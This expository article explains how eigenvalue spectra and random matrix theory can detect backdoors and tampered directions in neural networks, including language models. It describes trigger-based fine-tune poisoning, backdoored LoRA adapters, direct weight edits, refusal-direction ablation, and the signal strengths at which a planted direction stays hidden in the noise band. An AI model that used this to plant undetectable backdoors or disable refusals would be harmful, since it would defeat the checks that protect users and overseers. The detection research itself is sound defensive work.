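# Using eigenvalue spectra to detect tampered directions in neural networks

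## What a spectrum is and what tampering could do to it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, large tables of numbers that training sets through many small adjustments. Someone who controls part of the training data, or who edits the weights afterwards, can give the network a hidden behaviour. Spectral tests are one family of methods for detecting this tampering. They treat the numbers inside a network as matrices, measure how strongly each matrix varies or stretches along different directions, and look for directions that stand out. The baseline for comparison comes from random matrix theory, a branch of probability that predicts what the same calculation gives on pure noise.

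### The calculation on a small example

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers for the input and passes it on, and this vector is the layer's activation, or representation. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries. Suppose that a layer has only two, and that four inputs produce the activations (7, 4), (6, 5), (3, 2) and (4, 1). Stacked as rows, they form a data matrix with one row per input. The columns average 5 and 3, and subtracting those averages leaves the centred matrix

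$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\\-2&-1\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance matrix is $C = X^\top X/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&2\\2&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal holds the variance of each entry. The 2 off the diagonal is positive because the two entries tend to rise and fall together.

A direction is a unit vector $v$, and the data have variance $v^\top C v$ along it. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the directions that $C$ scales without turning, so that $Cv=\lambda v$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along its eigenvector. Here the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has eigenvalue 4.5 and the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ has eigenvalue 0.5. These two eigenvalues are the spectrum, and they add up to the total variance, 5. The first direction, along which both entries grow together, accounts for 90% of that variance.

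The singular value decomposition does a similar job for any matrix, square or not. It writes the matrix as a sum of terms $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, where the $u_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, as are the $v_i$, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ are non-negative numbers. For a centred data matrix, the $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of the covariance, and $\lambda_i=\sigma_i^2/n$. The matrix $X$ above has singular values $\sqrt{18}$ and $\sqrt2$, so its covariance has eigenvalues $18/4=4.5$ and $2/4=0.5$. The singular values of a weight matrix describe how the layer scales its inputs rather than how data varies, because the rows of a weight matrix are not data. A vector that enters the layer along $v_i$ leaves it along $u_i$, with its length multiplied by $\sigma_i$.

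Suppose an attacker adds a fifth input with activation (10, −2), well off the line along which the others spread. The covariance now has eigenvalues of 8.4 and 3.6, and its top eigenvector is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which points from the ordinary inputs towards the altered one. Spectral detection relies on this effect. If the fifth activation is at (8, 0) instead, the eigenvalues are 3.6 and 3.28. The variance along the attacker's direction has risen from 0.5 to 3.28, but that direction still ranks second, behind variation that was already present. Someone who saw only these two eigenvalues could not tell which one reflected tampering, or whether either did.

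### Backdoors, fine-tuning and adapters

Most research on tampering concerns backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, a phrase or pattern that the attacker chose. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained a small language model to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A fraction of the training examples were altered, or poisoned, so that they began with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agreed with whatever the user suggested. When a user suggests Quito, the trained model still answers Lima unless the phrase is present, in which case it answers Quito.

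Two numbers measure how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's intended output, and it is near 100% in a working backdoor of Khilar's kind. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. A careful attacker leaves it unchanged (about 88% for these models), so ordinary testing is of little help. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes backdoor poisoning, which affects a small set of inputs, from availability poisoning, which degrades a model's performance overall and which routine performance metrics usually reveal.

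Khilar planted the backdoor during fine-tuning, which is further training of a base model on a smaller, more specialised data set. Subtracting the base model's matrix from the fine-tuned one gives the weight difference, $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$, which is the whole change that fine-tuning made to that matrix. A LoRA adapter stores such a difference compactly, as the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix of 3,000 by 3,000, the full difference has nine million entries, while an adapter of rank 16 needs only 96,000, and the product of its two matrices has at most 16 singular values above zero. People share these small files on public repositories such as Hugging Face, and whoever downloads one adds it to a base model they already have. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe an adapter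 that makes a model print "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears (a token is a word or a piece of one).

### Three origins of a tampered direction

Spectral methods assume that tampering corresponds to one or a few directions in activation space or weight space. Such a direction can have one of three different histories. People often conflate these, but a test that works for one may be useless for another.

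An attacker can plant the direction through poisoned data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, did this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They added 250 images with a small mark and a false label, equal to 5% of the images in the target class. The trained network assigned around 90% of marked test images to the attacker's chosen class and classified 92 to 93% of ordinary ones correctly, as a cleanly trained network does. The attacker does not edit the weights or choose where the direction lies. Training creates the direction because the mark predicts the label so well. The poisoned examples also remain in the data set, where a defender may find them.

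Editing the weights directly leaves no such evidence. The method of *BadEdit* (2024) treats one matrix inside a language model as a store of keys and values. The trigger produces a certain vector $k$ at that point in the network, the attacker works out which output vector $v'$ would lead to the desired behaviour, and a formula then changes the matrix $W$ to a $W'$ for which $W'k=v'$. An edit for a single such pair can be as small as one column vector times one row vector, a weight difference with exactly one non-zero singular value; the backdoor method uses several pairs so that the trigger works in more contexts. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors called TrojAI, note that 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts were enough, and that attack success was often near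 100% on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. A search through the training data finds nothing here, since the attacker put nothing there. (An attacker who runs the training can also alter the procedure itself, a route that Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, list separately.)

Finally, the direction may come from ordinary training, and the attacker only finds and exploits it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models they believed were clean and found 315 of these natural backdoors. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made one image classifier assign 94% of all test images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a film review model's ratings of 90% of the test sentences, presumably because of the website Rotten Tomatoes. Scanners built to detect planted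 backdoors found at most 65 of the 315.

Studies disagree about how dangerous natural backdoors are. Tao and colleagues consider them as dangerous as planted ones. Reese and colleagues found them weaker. After they excluded patches that had rediscovered a planted trigger, no patch resembling TrojAI's own triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. The two results are compatible, because TrojAI's evaluators had trained their models to resist manipulated inputs and tried only one shape of trigger, while Tao and colleagues took models from the internet and searched across many shapes.

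Safety behaviour can be exploitable in the same way. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that removing one direction, which nobody had planted, from the activations of a range of chat models largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests. This does not hold for every model. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing the best candidate direction from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B reversed only 4% of refusals while leaving the text coherent.

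### What a defender can take a spectrum of

A defender can examine the activations that a data set produces, the weights (or weight differences), or the activations that live inputs produce. The choice usually depends on which of these the defender can access.

| Object of the test | What the defender must have | What serves as the trusted reference |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on a data set | The suspect data and a model to run on them | The clean majority of the data, with an upper limit on how many examples are poisoned |
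| Weights alone | The suspect model's weights | Other models of the same design, some known to be clean and some known to be poisoned |
| Weight difference | The suspect's weights and the base model's, or just the adapter file | Clean fine-tunes of the same base model; for some methods, poisoned ones as well |
| Activations on live inputs | The running model, with access to its layers | Directions fixed in advance, and a record of normal traffic |

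Testing a data set has the lightest reference requirements. The method of Tran and colleagues, which looks for a "spectral signature", doesn't need a model certified as clean, because the honest examples in each class outnumber the poisoned ones and so define what is normal. It does need the poisoned examples to be in the data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) show how much this matters in *Watch the Weights*, using a chat model whose backdoor makes it comply with harmful requests. They pooled triggered and untriggered prompts and applied principal component analysis, the eigenvector calculation from the small example above. The two groups separated when the pool contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10.

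A defender can examine a model's weights without guessing the trigger, but it is hard to know what those weights would have looked like without tampering. Reese and colleagues explain that networks trained from scratch start from different random numbers and end up with very different weights, so there is little to compare a suspect with. Fine-tuned models stay close to their base, which makes the weight difference far easier to probe. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried their method on raw weights, without subtracting a base model, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to near chance on others. Even the base model may not be enough of a reference. Khilar's method also uses about five clean fine-tunes of the same base, which need not be for the same task. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needs only the adapter file to screen a new adapter, but they had to train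 it on 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each model family. Someone checking one download probably won't assemble such a collection, though a company that screens thousands of uploads might.

A live input produces one activation vector at a given point in the network, and a single vector has no spectrum worth analysing. The defender therefore computes the directions beforehand and measures how far each new input's activation vector extends along them. Zhong and Raghunathan use the singular vectors of the weight difference as the directions, record the range of values that ordinary conversations produce, and flag any input with a value outside that range.

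These tests cannot replace one another. Tajalli and colleagues measured ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers and found that attacks which leave little trace in the activations often leave a clear one in the weights, and vice versa. They point out that activation measurements depend on the data the tester uses, while weight measurements depend on the mechanism that implements the backdoor.

### Finding structure and finding tampering

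The usual first step, whichever matrix is studied, is to compare its spectrum with that of pure noise. If the noise entries are independent, the Marchenko-Pastur law describes the noise spectrum, a continuous band called the bulk. An eigenvalue clearly above the bulk is called a spike and is good evidence that the matrix contains something other than noise.

Training puts structure into a network, so even a clean network should contain more than noise. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, the top singular value for the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613 after they added backdoored images of aeroplanes labelled as birds. For the cat class, it rose from 1,017 to 1,884 after poisoning. The increase is plain when both values are available, but an auditor usually has only the later one. Clean classes also differ from one another, so no single threshold can identify suspicious classes in every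 case.

Prominent directions in weight differences can also have innocent explanations. Zhong and Raghunathan examined the leading singular directions of popular instruction-tuned models and found that they corresponded to mathematical problem solving, emoji use and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. For OLMo, a model whose fine-tuning data are public, they could trace the directions to the data. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference acts on it, in two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The two rankings correlated at +0.78, so the score mostly reflected the base model.

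Inferring structure from a spike requires only a noise baseline, but inferring tampering from that structure requires some idea of what an untampered network of the same kind looks like. If nearly every clean network of a given type has spikes, then a spike is about as likely without tampering as with it, and finding one should leave the odds of tampering roughly unchanged, no matter how far it is above the bulk. A significance test against noise can then return a vanishingly small p-value without providing evidence of an attacker.

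Khilar's remedy was to measure how many standard deviations each token's score was above the average of the clean fine-tunes. The method recovered no triggers without this step, but with it the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 backdoors whose maker had not tried to evade the test. Khilar ranks tokens instead of eigenvalues, but a spectral test also needs this kind of reference.

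A clean reference does not help detect directions that ordinary training produced, however. If every fine-tune of a base model inherits the same natural backdoor, comparing the suspect with other fine-tunes will not reveal it. The activations may not help much either. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, plotted the activations of CodeBERT, a model that analyses program code. Inputs with planted triggers formed separate clusters in the deeper layers, while inputs with natural triggers stayed mixed in with clean ones at every layer. The plots are two-dimensional and were made with t-SNE, which distorts distances, so they do not show that a covariance test would fail. But they suggest that a model can pass a test for planted directions and still have a weakness that an attacker can use.

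## Working out what pure noise would look like

Whether an eigenvalue counts as a spike depends on the spectrum that noise alone would produce. Suppose every entry of an activation vector varied independently with variance 1. The true variance would then be 1 in every direction, but eigenvalues computed from a finite number of inputs would still spread above and below 1. In a layer of realistic size, the largest can be hundreds of times the smallest.

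### Why independent noise gives unequal eigenvalues

Take two entries that are independent, each with variance 1. In any finite sample they will show some accidental correlation $c$, and (ignoring errors in the variances themselves) the measured covariance matrix is

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $1+c$ and $1-c$. For $n$ inputs, $c$ has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$. With 100 inputs the eigenvalues therefore come out at roughly 1.1 and 0.9, although there is nothing to find.

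With $p$ entries instead of two, there are about $p^2/2$ accidental correlations, and their effects accumulate. The squared eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries. Applied to $C-I$, the difference between the measured covariance and the true one, this gives

$$\frac1p\sum_i(\lambda_i-1)^2=\frac1p\sum_{j,k}(C_{jk}-I_{jk})^2\approx\frac1p\cdot p^2\cdot\frac1n=\frac pn .$$

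The typical distance of an eigenvalue from 1 is thus $\sqrt{p/n}$, where $p/n$ is the aspect ratio. More inputs shrink each accidental correlation, but more dimensions add more of them, so the distance depends only on the ratio.

The measured variance is much more accurate along a direction picked in advance. For unit noise with 5,000 inputs, it is usually within 0.02 of 1. But the top eigenvector is picked using the sample itself, as the direction in the whole space with the most variance in that sample.

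### The Marchenko-Pastur law

In 1967 Marchenko and Pastur worked out the whole distribution. Let the noise have variance $\sigma^2$, and let $p$ and $n$ grow together with the aspect ratio $q=p/n$ held constant. The eigenvalues of the sample covariance then have the density

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi q\,\sigma^2\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\sigma^2\left(1\pm\sqrt q\right)^2$$

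between the edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$, and none lie outside. (If there are fewer inputs than dimensions, a further $p-n$ eigenvalues are exactly zero.)

Consider a layer of 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 inputs, with unit-variance noise. The aspect ratio is 0.8192 and its square root is 0.905, so the edges are $0.095^2\approx0.009$ and $1.905^2\approx3.63$. An eigenvalue of 3 in such a layer, three times the true variance in every direction, is unremarkable. Collecting more inputs narrows the band, but slowly:

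| Inputs, for 4,096 dimensions | Aspect ratio | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8.19 | 3.47 (and 3,596 zeros) | 14.92 |
| 5,000 | 0.819 | 0.009 | 3.63 |
| 20,000 | 0.205 | 0.30 | 2.11 |
| 100,000 | 0.041 | 0.64 | 1.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.88 | 1.13 |

The law does not require the noise to be Gaussian. Bun, Bouchaud and Potters (2016) explain in their review of the field, *Cleaning large Correlation Matrices*, that it holds for a very broad range of distributions, although very heavy tails destroy the sharp upper edge. In the form above, the law does require the entries to be independent of one another and to share one variance, and the inputs to be independent too. A trained network's activations are generally not independent of one another, even when nobody has tampered with the network.

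### From heavy nuclei to stock prices

The practice of comparing a real spectrum with a random one comes from nuclear physics. In the 1950s physicists had measured many energy levels of heavy nuclei and could not explain them. The levels are the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the interactions inside the nucleus, and nobody knew those interactions in detail. Eugene Wigner replaced the unknown matrix with a symmetric one filled with independent random numbers. This could not predict any individual level, but it predicted the statistics of the gaps between neighbouring levels, and experiments agreed with it. In units of the average gap, a gap $s$ has probability density close to

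$$P(s)=\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4},$$

which is zero at $s=0$, so two levels rarely lie very close together.

Unlike in most model testing, the informative results here are the ones that depart from the model. The random matrix represents an average over all possible interactions, so we learn nothing specific about a nucleus that agrees with it. Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues (1999) explain in *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series* that departures identify the non-random properties of the system. A spectral test for tampering uses the same reasoning.

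The best-documented test of this approach on messy data comes from finance. In the 1998 preprint *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues examined the daily price changes of 406 S&P 500 stocks over 1,309 days. The stocks correspond to the entries of an activation vector, and the days to inputs. The team rescaled each stock's changes to mean 0 and variance 1, so the eigenvalues had to add up to 406. With an aspect ratio of 0.31, pure noise should have given eigenvalues between 0.20 and 2.42.

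The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times the upper edge, or roughly 60. Its eigenvector had nearly equal components on all the stocks, so it described the whole market rising and falling together. Pure noise was clearly the wrong model for the full matrix, but it could still fit the rest. The market accounted for about 15% of the total variance, so Laloux and colleagues attributed the remaining 85% to noise and redrew the curve with $\sigma^2=0.85$. Several other eigenvalues were still above the new edge. If those also reflected real structure, the noise variance had to be even lower, so the researchers let $\sigma^2$ vary freely and found the best fit at 0.74. With that value, 94% of the eigenvalues fell within the band. The remaining 6%, about 24 eigenvalues, carried 26% of the variance.

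Recomputing the edges shows how much depends on this one number:

| Assumed noise variance | Reason for the choice | Lower edge | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is noise | 0.20 | 2.42 |
| 0.85 | Everything except the market is noise | 0.17 | 2.06 |
| 0.74 | Best fit to the bulk | 0.15 | 1.79 |

An eigenvalue of 2 is noise on the first two assumptions and signal on the third. The 26% also appears to be the remainder after the fit assigns 74% to noise, not a separate measurement. The procedure is somewhat circular, because the fit determines where the bulk ends on the assumption that everything in the bulk is noise of a single variance. The same change in variance from 1 to 0.74 would lower the upper edge for the 4,096-dimensional layer from 3.63 to 2.69. An auditor who chooses the variance after seeing the spectrum therefore has a good deal of control over how many directions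 count as suspicious.

### Looking at the eigenvectors

Laloux and colleagues used a second test that required no fitted parameters. If an eigenvector contains no information, it points in a random direction. In a high-dimensional space, the components of a random direction follow a standard normal distribution when scaled so that their squares average 1. Physicists call this the Porter-Thomas distribution in this setting. Five eigenvectors from well inside the band matched it extremely well. The market eigenvector did not, as expected, because its components are all about the same.

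This test depends on the coordinates being meaningful. Each coordinate here is a company, and real influences tend to act on all companies or on a recognisable group of them. A planted direction in a network could be spread over thousands of neurons in no obvious pattern, and its components might then look Gaussian. So a departure from Porter-Thomas is evidence of structure, but an outlying eigenvector that fits Porter-Thomas could still reflect real structure.

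Plerou and colleagues repeated the exercise on the 1,000 largest US stocks, using price changes over half-hour intervals in 1994 and 1995. The predicted band ran from 0.37 to 1.94, and the largest eigenvalue was about 50. In a longer study, *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (2001), Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues checked that the outliers were not a side effect of the finite sample by simulating 1,000 unrelated series of the same length, 6,448 intervals. The simulated eigenvalues stayed close to the theoretical band.

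They also identified the outliers. The top eigenvector's movements had a correlation of 0.85 with the S&P 500 index. After they removed its influence, most of the other outlying eigenvectors corresponded to recognisable groups of companies, such as banks, car makers, drug manufacturers or paper producers. One eigenvector mixed telecommunications, metal mining and banking firms. They first took this for a failure, then noticed that the firms did significant business in Latin America.

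Real structure should also persist over time, so they computed the eigenvectors separately in different periods and took the scalar product of each eigenvector with its later counterpart. A value of 1 means the direction has not moved, while two random directions among 422 stocks typically give about 0.05. For the market eigenvector, the value was around 0.85 after one year in the half-hourly data and around 0.8 after 30 years in daily data on 422 stocks. The other outliers were less stable the closer their eigenvalues were to the edge of the band. A defender can run a similar check by splitting a data set in half and comparing the outlying directions, although halving the number of inputs doubles the aspect ratio and widens the band.

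A few eigenvalues also lay below the band, at about 0.25, and each of their eigenvectors involved only a handful of stocks. In 1999 the group suggested that these companies were uncorrelated with each other, but by 2001 it had found that they were correlated. The smallest eigenvalue corresponded to Texas Instruments and Micron Technology, the most strongly correlated pair in the sample, with a correlation of 0.64. As the two-entry matrix above shows, a real correlation $c$ produces a small eigenvalue $1-c$ as well as a large one $1+c$, so looking only for unusually large eigenvalues would miss half of the evidence.

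### Real correlations inside the bulk

So far the evidence supports a simple reading in which eigenvalues outside the band are information and those inside are noise, and Plerou and colleagues came close to endorsing it. They tested the gaps between the bulk eigenvalues against Wigner's formula, using a parameter that is 1 for a random matrix and 0 for unrelated eigenvalues, and measured 0.99 ± 0.02. They concluded that the genuine correlations were in the departures from random matrix theory. But this result does not establish that the underlying variances are equal, because, as they point out, matrices with very different spectra share the same gap statistics.

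Kwapień, Drożdż and Oświęcimka tested this more directly in *The bulk of the stock market correlation matrix is not pure noise* (2005). If the bulk is noise, its eigenvalues should converge towards a single value as the data accumulate. They used five-minute prices for 100 large American companies over about two years, or some 40,000 observations per stock. At that aspect ratio, about 0.0025, noise eigenvalues should lie between 0.90 and 1.10. After they removed the two strongest common factors, only 49% of the eigenvalues fell within this band. They then cut the same data into short windows with an aspect ratio of one third, close to that of Laloux and colleagues. The band widened to between 0.18 and 2.49, and 89% of the eigenvalues fell inside it.

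The shorter windows had a wider noise band that hid weaker correlations; the market had not become more random. The other 51% may not all reflect correlations spread throughout the bulk, because Kwapień and colleagues removed only two factors. Any strong industry factors that remained would take up part of the eigenvalues' fixed total and push the other eigenvalues down, perhaps below such a narrow band. Stock returns also have heavy tails and periods of high volatility, both of which can widen the spectrum of otherwise unrelated series.

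A simulation avoids these complications because the true correlations are known. Guhr and Kälber, in *A New Method to Estimate the Noise in Financial Correlation Matrices* (2002), simulated 508 companies, of which 252 belonged to six industries and 256 to none. With 1,650 time steps, the spectrum looked like that of the real market, with a single bulk between 0 and 2 and a few isolated large eigenvalues. With 20,000 and 50,000 steps, the bulk separated into a group around 1 from the unconnected companies and a group around 0.5 from the industries. Most of the eigenvalues that reflected the industry correlations had therefore been indistinguishable from noise at 1,650 steps.

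One can get some of this information without waiting for more data. Burda and Jurkiewicz, in *Signal and Noise in Financial Correlation Matrices* (2003), give exact relations between averages over the true eigenvalues and averages over the measured ones. If $m_1$ is the mean of the measured eigenvalues and $m_2$ the mean of their squares, then the mean square of the true eigenvalues is

$$M_2=m_2-q\,m_1^2 .$$

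For pure unit-variance noise, $m_2$ is $1+q$ and the formula correctly returns 1. A higher value means that the true variances are unequal, even if no eigenvalue lies outside the band. Burda and Jurkiewicz also fitted the bulk of Laloux and colleagues' data with six distinct true eigenvalues instead of one, and the fit was better. Some improvement is expected from a model with many more adjustable parameters, so this is weaker evidence than the simulation.

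These averages work well for detecting correlations that involve many dimensions, but they are nearly useless for a single planted direction. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, raising the true variance along one direction from 1 to 1.5 changes $M_2$ by about 0.0003.

### How covariance cleaning changed

Investors care about this because they use the covariance matrix to choose portfolios, and errors in it make some portfolios look safer than they are. The first remedy based on random matrix theory was clipping, which keeps the eigenvalues above the upper edge and replaces all the others with their average. Bun and colleagues describe two main faults in clipping. First, the aspect ratio that best fits real data often differs from the nominal one, since returns on successive days are not quite independent. Second, clipping leaves the outliers unchanged even though sampling noise inflates them.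 A very large outlier should be reduced by about twice the aspect ratio.

In *Maximal spanning trees, asset graphs and random matrix denoising*, Heimo, Kaski and Saramäki (2008) built networks of 116 companies from original and clipped correlation matrices by linking the pairs with the strongest correlations. Sensible groups of companies appeared in both, but they were somewhat clearer in the original matrices, because clipping had averaged out some of the information about which companies belonged together.

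Other methods adjust all the eigenvalues, whichever side of the edge they fall on. Linear shrinkage, which is older than clipping, moves each one the same fraction of the way towards 1. The newer rotationally invariant estimator, which Bun and colleagues favour, keeps the measured eigenvectors and uses the whole spectrum to calculate a separate correction for each eigenvalue. They tested the alternatives on 500 stocks per region, estimating correlations over 1,000 days and measuring the risk of the resulting portfolios over the next 60. For US portfolios designed to minimise variance, annual volatility was 15.0% when correlations were ignored, 11.6% with the raw matrix, 10.6% after clipping and 10.4% with the rotationally invariant estimator. Clipping achieved most of the improvement over the raw matrix there. But for European portfolios that bet on yesterday's price moves reversing, volatility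 was 9.65% with the raw matrix, 9.35% after clipping and 7.85% with the newer method.

This is good evidence that the bulk contains usable information. It helps a defender less than an investor, because these estimators correct the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. Bun and colleagues note that eigenvectors in the bulk retain very little information about the true directions. A defender may be able to detect structure in the bulk without finding the direction needed to remove a backdoor.

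### A significance threshold at the edge

The edges of the Marchenko-Pastur law are exact only for infinitely large matrices. In a finite one, the largest noise eigenvalue varies from sample to sample and sometimes lands above the edge. Craig Tracy and Harold Widom found the distribution that describes this variation. For unit-variance noise,

$$\lambda_1\approx\lambda_++s\,u,\qquad s=\sqrt q\;\lambda_+^{2/3}\,p^{-2/3},$$

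where $u$ is a random number from the Tracy-Widom distribution. It exceeds 0.98 in 5% of cases and 2.02 in 1%, according to the percentiles in *Accuracy of the Tracy–Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues* (2012). This leads to a rule of thumb from the statistician Iain Johnstone, which *Application of Random Matrix Theory in High-Dimensional Statistics* (2024) repeats: about 95% of the distribution lies below the edge plus one unit of $s$.

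In the layer with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 inputs, $p^{2/3}$ is exactly 256 and $s$ is 0.0084. The 5% threshold is therefore 3.638 and the 1% threshold 3.646, both barely above the edge at 3.629. To get a p-value, one subtracts the edge from the observed eigenvalue, divides by $s$, and looks up how often a Tracy-Widom variable is at least that large. *On the largest eigenvalue of Wishart matrices with identity covariance* found in simulations that the approximation is reasonably good in the upper tail even when one dimension is small.

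If the largest eigenvalue passes the test, the next step is to test the second. *Spectral gene set enrichment (SGSE)* (2014), which describes a method for analysing gene activity, assigns a p-value to each principal component in turn. This relies on Johnstone's result that, when $k$ eigenvalues reflect real structure, the next one approximately follows the same distribution. Bun and colleagues describe a variant that subtracts each significant component from the data, recomputes the threshold and repeats until no eigenvalue exceeds it.

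These p-values can be very misleading because they account only for sampling variation. Suppose the layer's largest eigenvalue is 3.75, which is 14 units of $s$ above the edge and gives a vanishingly small p-value. If the noise variance is really 1.04 instead of 1, the edge is at 3.77 and the eigenvalue is inside the band. In the stock data, $s$ was about 0.018, while choosing a variance of 0.74 instead of 1 moved the edge by 0.63. An error in the baseline can easily be larger than the Tracy-Widom correction, and this error does not shrink as the matrix grows.

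### Applying the method where there is an attacker

The noise band can be calculated for activations as it was for stocks, wherever its assumptions hold, and outliers can again be checked in a second sample. Interpreting the outliers is harder. Nobody had arranged the stock market to defeat a spectral test, and its outliers were legitimate. The largest reflected the market as a whole and the next ones reflected industries, so analysts wanted to keep them and discard the rest. A defender who treated outliers as tampering and deleted them would have removed this real structure from the stock data, starting with the market-wide component.

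Stability doesn't separate the two cases either. A reliable backdoor should produce a similar direction in both halves of a poisoned data set if each half contains enough poisoned examples, just as the market eigenvector persisted for decades. Plerou and colleagues could explain their outliers using outside knowledge, the name and industry of every company, but a network's neurons have no such labels.

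Correlations hidden in the bulk are a greater concern when someone has put them there. In finance, they were weak because the influences behind them happened to be, and more data gradually revealed them. An attacker can aim for a direction so weak that its eigenvalue stays inside the noise band for the number of inputs a defender is likely to have. Poisoned examples may also be too rare for the defender to collect many more.

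## How strong a planted direction must be to show

In the simplest model of a planted direction, two exact formulas give how much variance the direction must add before its eigenvalue leaves the noise band, and how closely the top eigenvector then aligns with the direction.

### The spiked covariance model

Suppose activations have variance $1+s$ along one unit vector $v$ and variance 1 in every direction orthogonal to it. (This $s$ is unrelated to the Tracy-Widom scale above.) The true covariance is then $I+s\,vv^\top$. Johnstone proposed this spiked covariance model in 2001 to account for data in which a few eigenvalues lie outside the bulk, such as a set of 162 recordings of a single speech sound.

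With unlimited data the top eigenvalue would simply be $1+s$. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out what happens when the aspect ratio $q=p/n$ stays fixed as the matrix grows:

$$\lambda_1\to\begin{cases}(1+\sqrt q)^2 & \text{if } s\le\sqrt q,\\[2pt] (1+s)\left(1+\dfrac qs\right) & \text{if } s>\sqrt q.\end{cases}$$

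When the planted direction's strength $s$ is at or below the threshold $\sqrt q$, the top eigenvalue is at the upper edge of the bulk, as it would be with pure noise. Above the threshold, it separates from the bulk, and sampling noise inflates it above its true value of $1+s$.

Their proof covered complex-valued Gaussian data, and they conjectured that the threshold was the same for real data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved this for real data, Gaussian or not, at any aspect ratio. They also simulated 2,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, with true variances of 3 and 4 along two directions. The formula predicts eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67. Gaussian data gave 3.78 and 4.59, and data made only of +1s and −1s gave 3.76 and 4.67. With a tenth as many dimensions and samples, Gaussian data gave 3.55 and 4.66, so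 the formula is usable for matrices far smaller than a modern network layer.

The top eigenvector $\hat v$ goes through the same transition. Its squared overlap with the true direction tends to

$$(\hat v^\top v)^2\to\frac{1-q/s^2}{1+q/s}\qquad\text{if } s>\sqrt q,$$

and to zero otherwise. A value of 1 would mean perfect recovery. Below the threshold, the top eigenvector is no better than a direction picked at random.

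### Why there is a threshold at all

Baik and colleagues wrote that they had no intuitive reason for the critical value. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices*, supplied one. Let $\lambda_k$ be the eigenvalues that the noise alone would have given, and $v_k$ the component of the planted direction along the $k$-th noise eigenvector. Any new eigenvalue $z$ that the spike creates must satisfy

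$$\sum_k v_k^2\,\frac{\lambda_k}{z-\lambda_k}=\frac1s .$$

The planted direction has no special relation to the noise, so each $v_k^2$ is about $1/p$ and the left side is an average over the Marchenko-Pastur law. This average is close to zero far above the band and grows as $z$ decreases. The spike's eigenvalue is the $z$ at which the average equals $1/s$. Because the density of noise eigenvalues falls to zero at the upper edge, the average stays finite there, at $1/\sqrt q$. If $s < \sqrt q$, then $1/s$ is larger than this value and no $z$ above the band solves the equation. If $s > \sqrt q$, the solution is $z = (1+s)(1+q/s)$.

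### The spike that poisoned examples create

Suppose that an attacker poisons a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples, and that poisoning shifts an activation by the same vector $D$ each time. Let $d$ be the length of $D$ in noise standard deviations. The average of the whole data set moves by $\varepsilon D$, which leaves the poisoned examples at a distance $(1-\varepsilon)d$ from it and the clean ones at a distance $\varepsilon d$ on the other side. The extra variance along $D$ is therefore

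$$s=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2d^2+(1-\varepsilon)\varepsilon^2d^2=\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2 .$$

The extra variance here comes from a shift that is either present or absent. This differs slightly from Johnstone's model, but the formulas are the same. In a second paper, *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices* (2011), Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi treat noise plus a fixed low-rank matrix, the form a poisoned data matrix takes, and get the same eigenvalue and overlap.

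For the same 4,096-dimensional layer, 5,000 clean examples and 125 poisoned ones give an aspect ratio of $4096/5125=0.799$, so the threshold is $\sqrt q=0.894$ and the upper edge is 3.59. The poisoned fraction is 2.44%, so $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)=0.0238$. The shift becomes visible when $0.0238\,d^2$ exceeds 0.894, or $d>6.1$.

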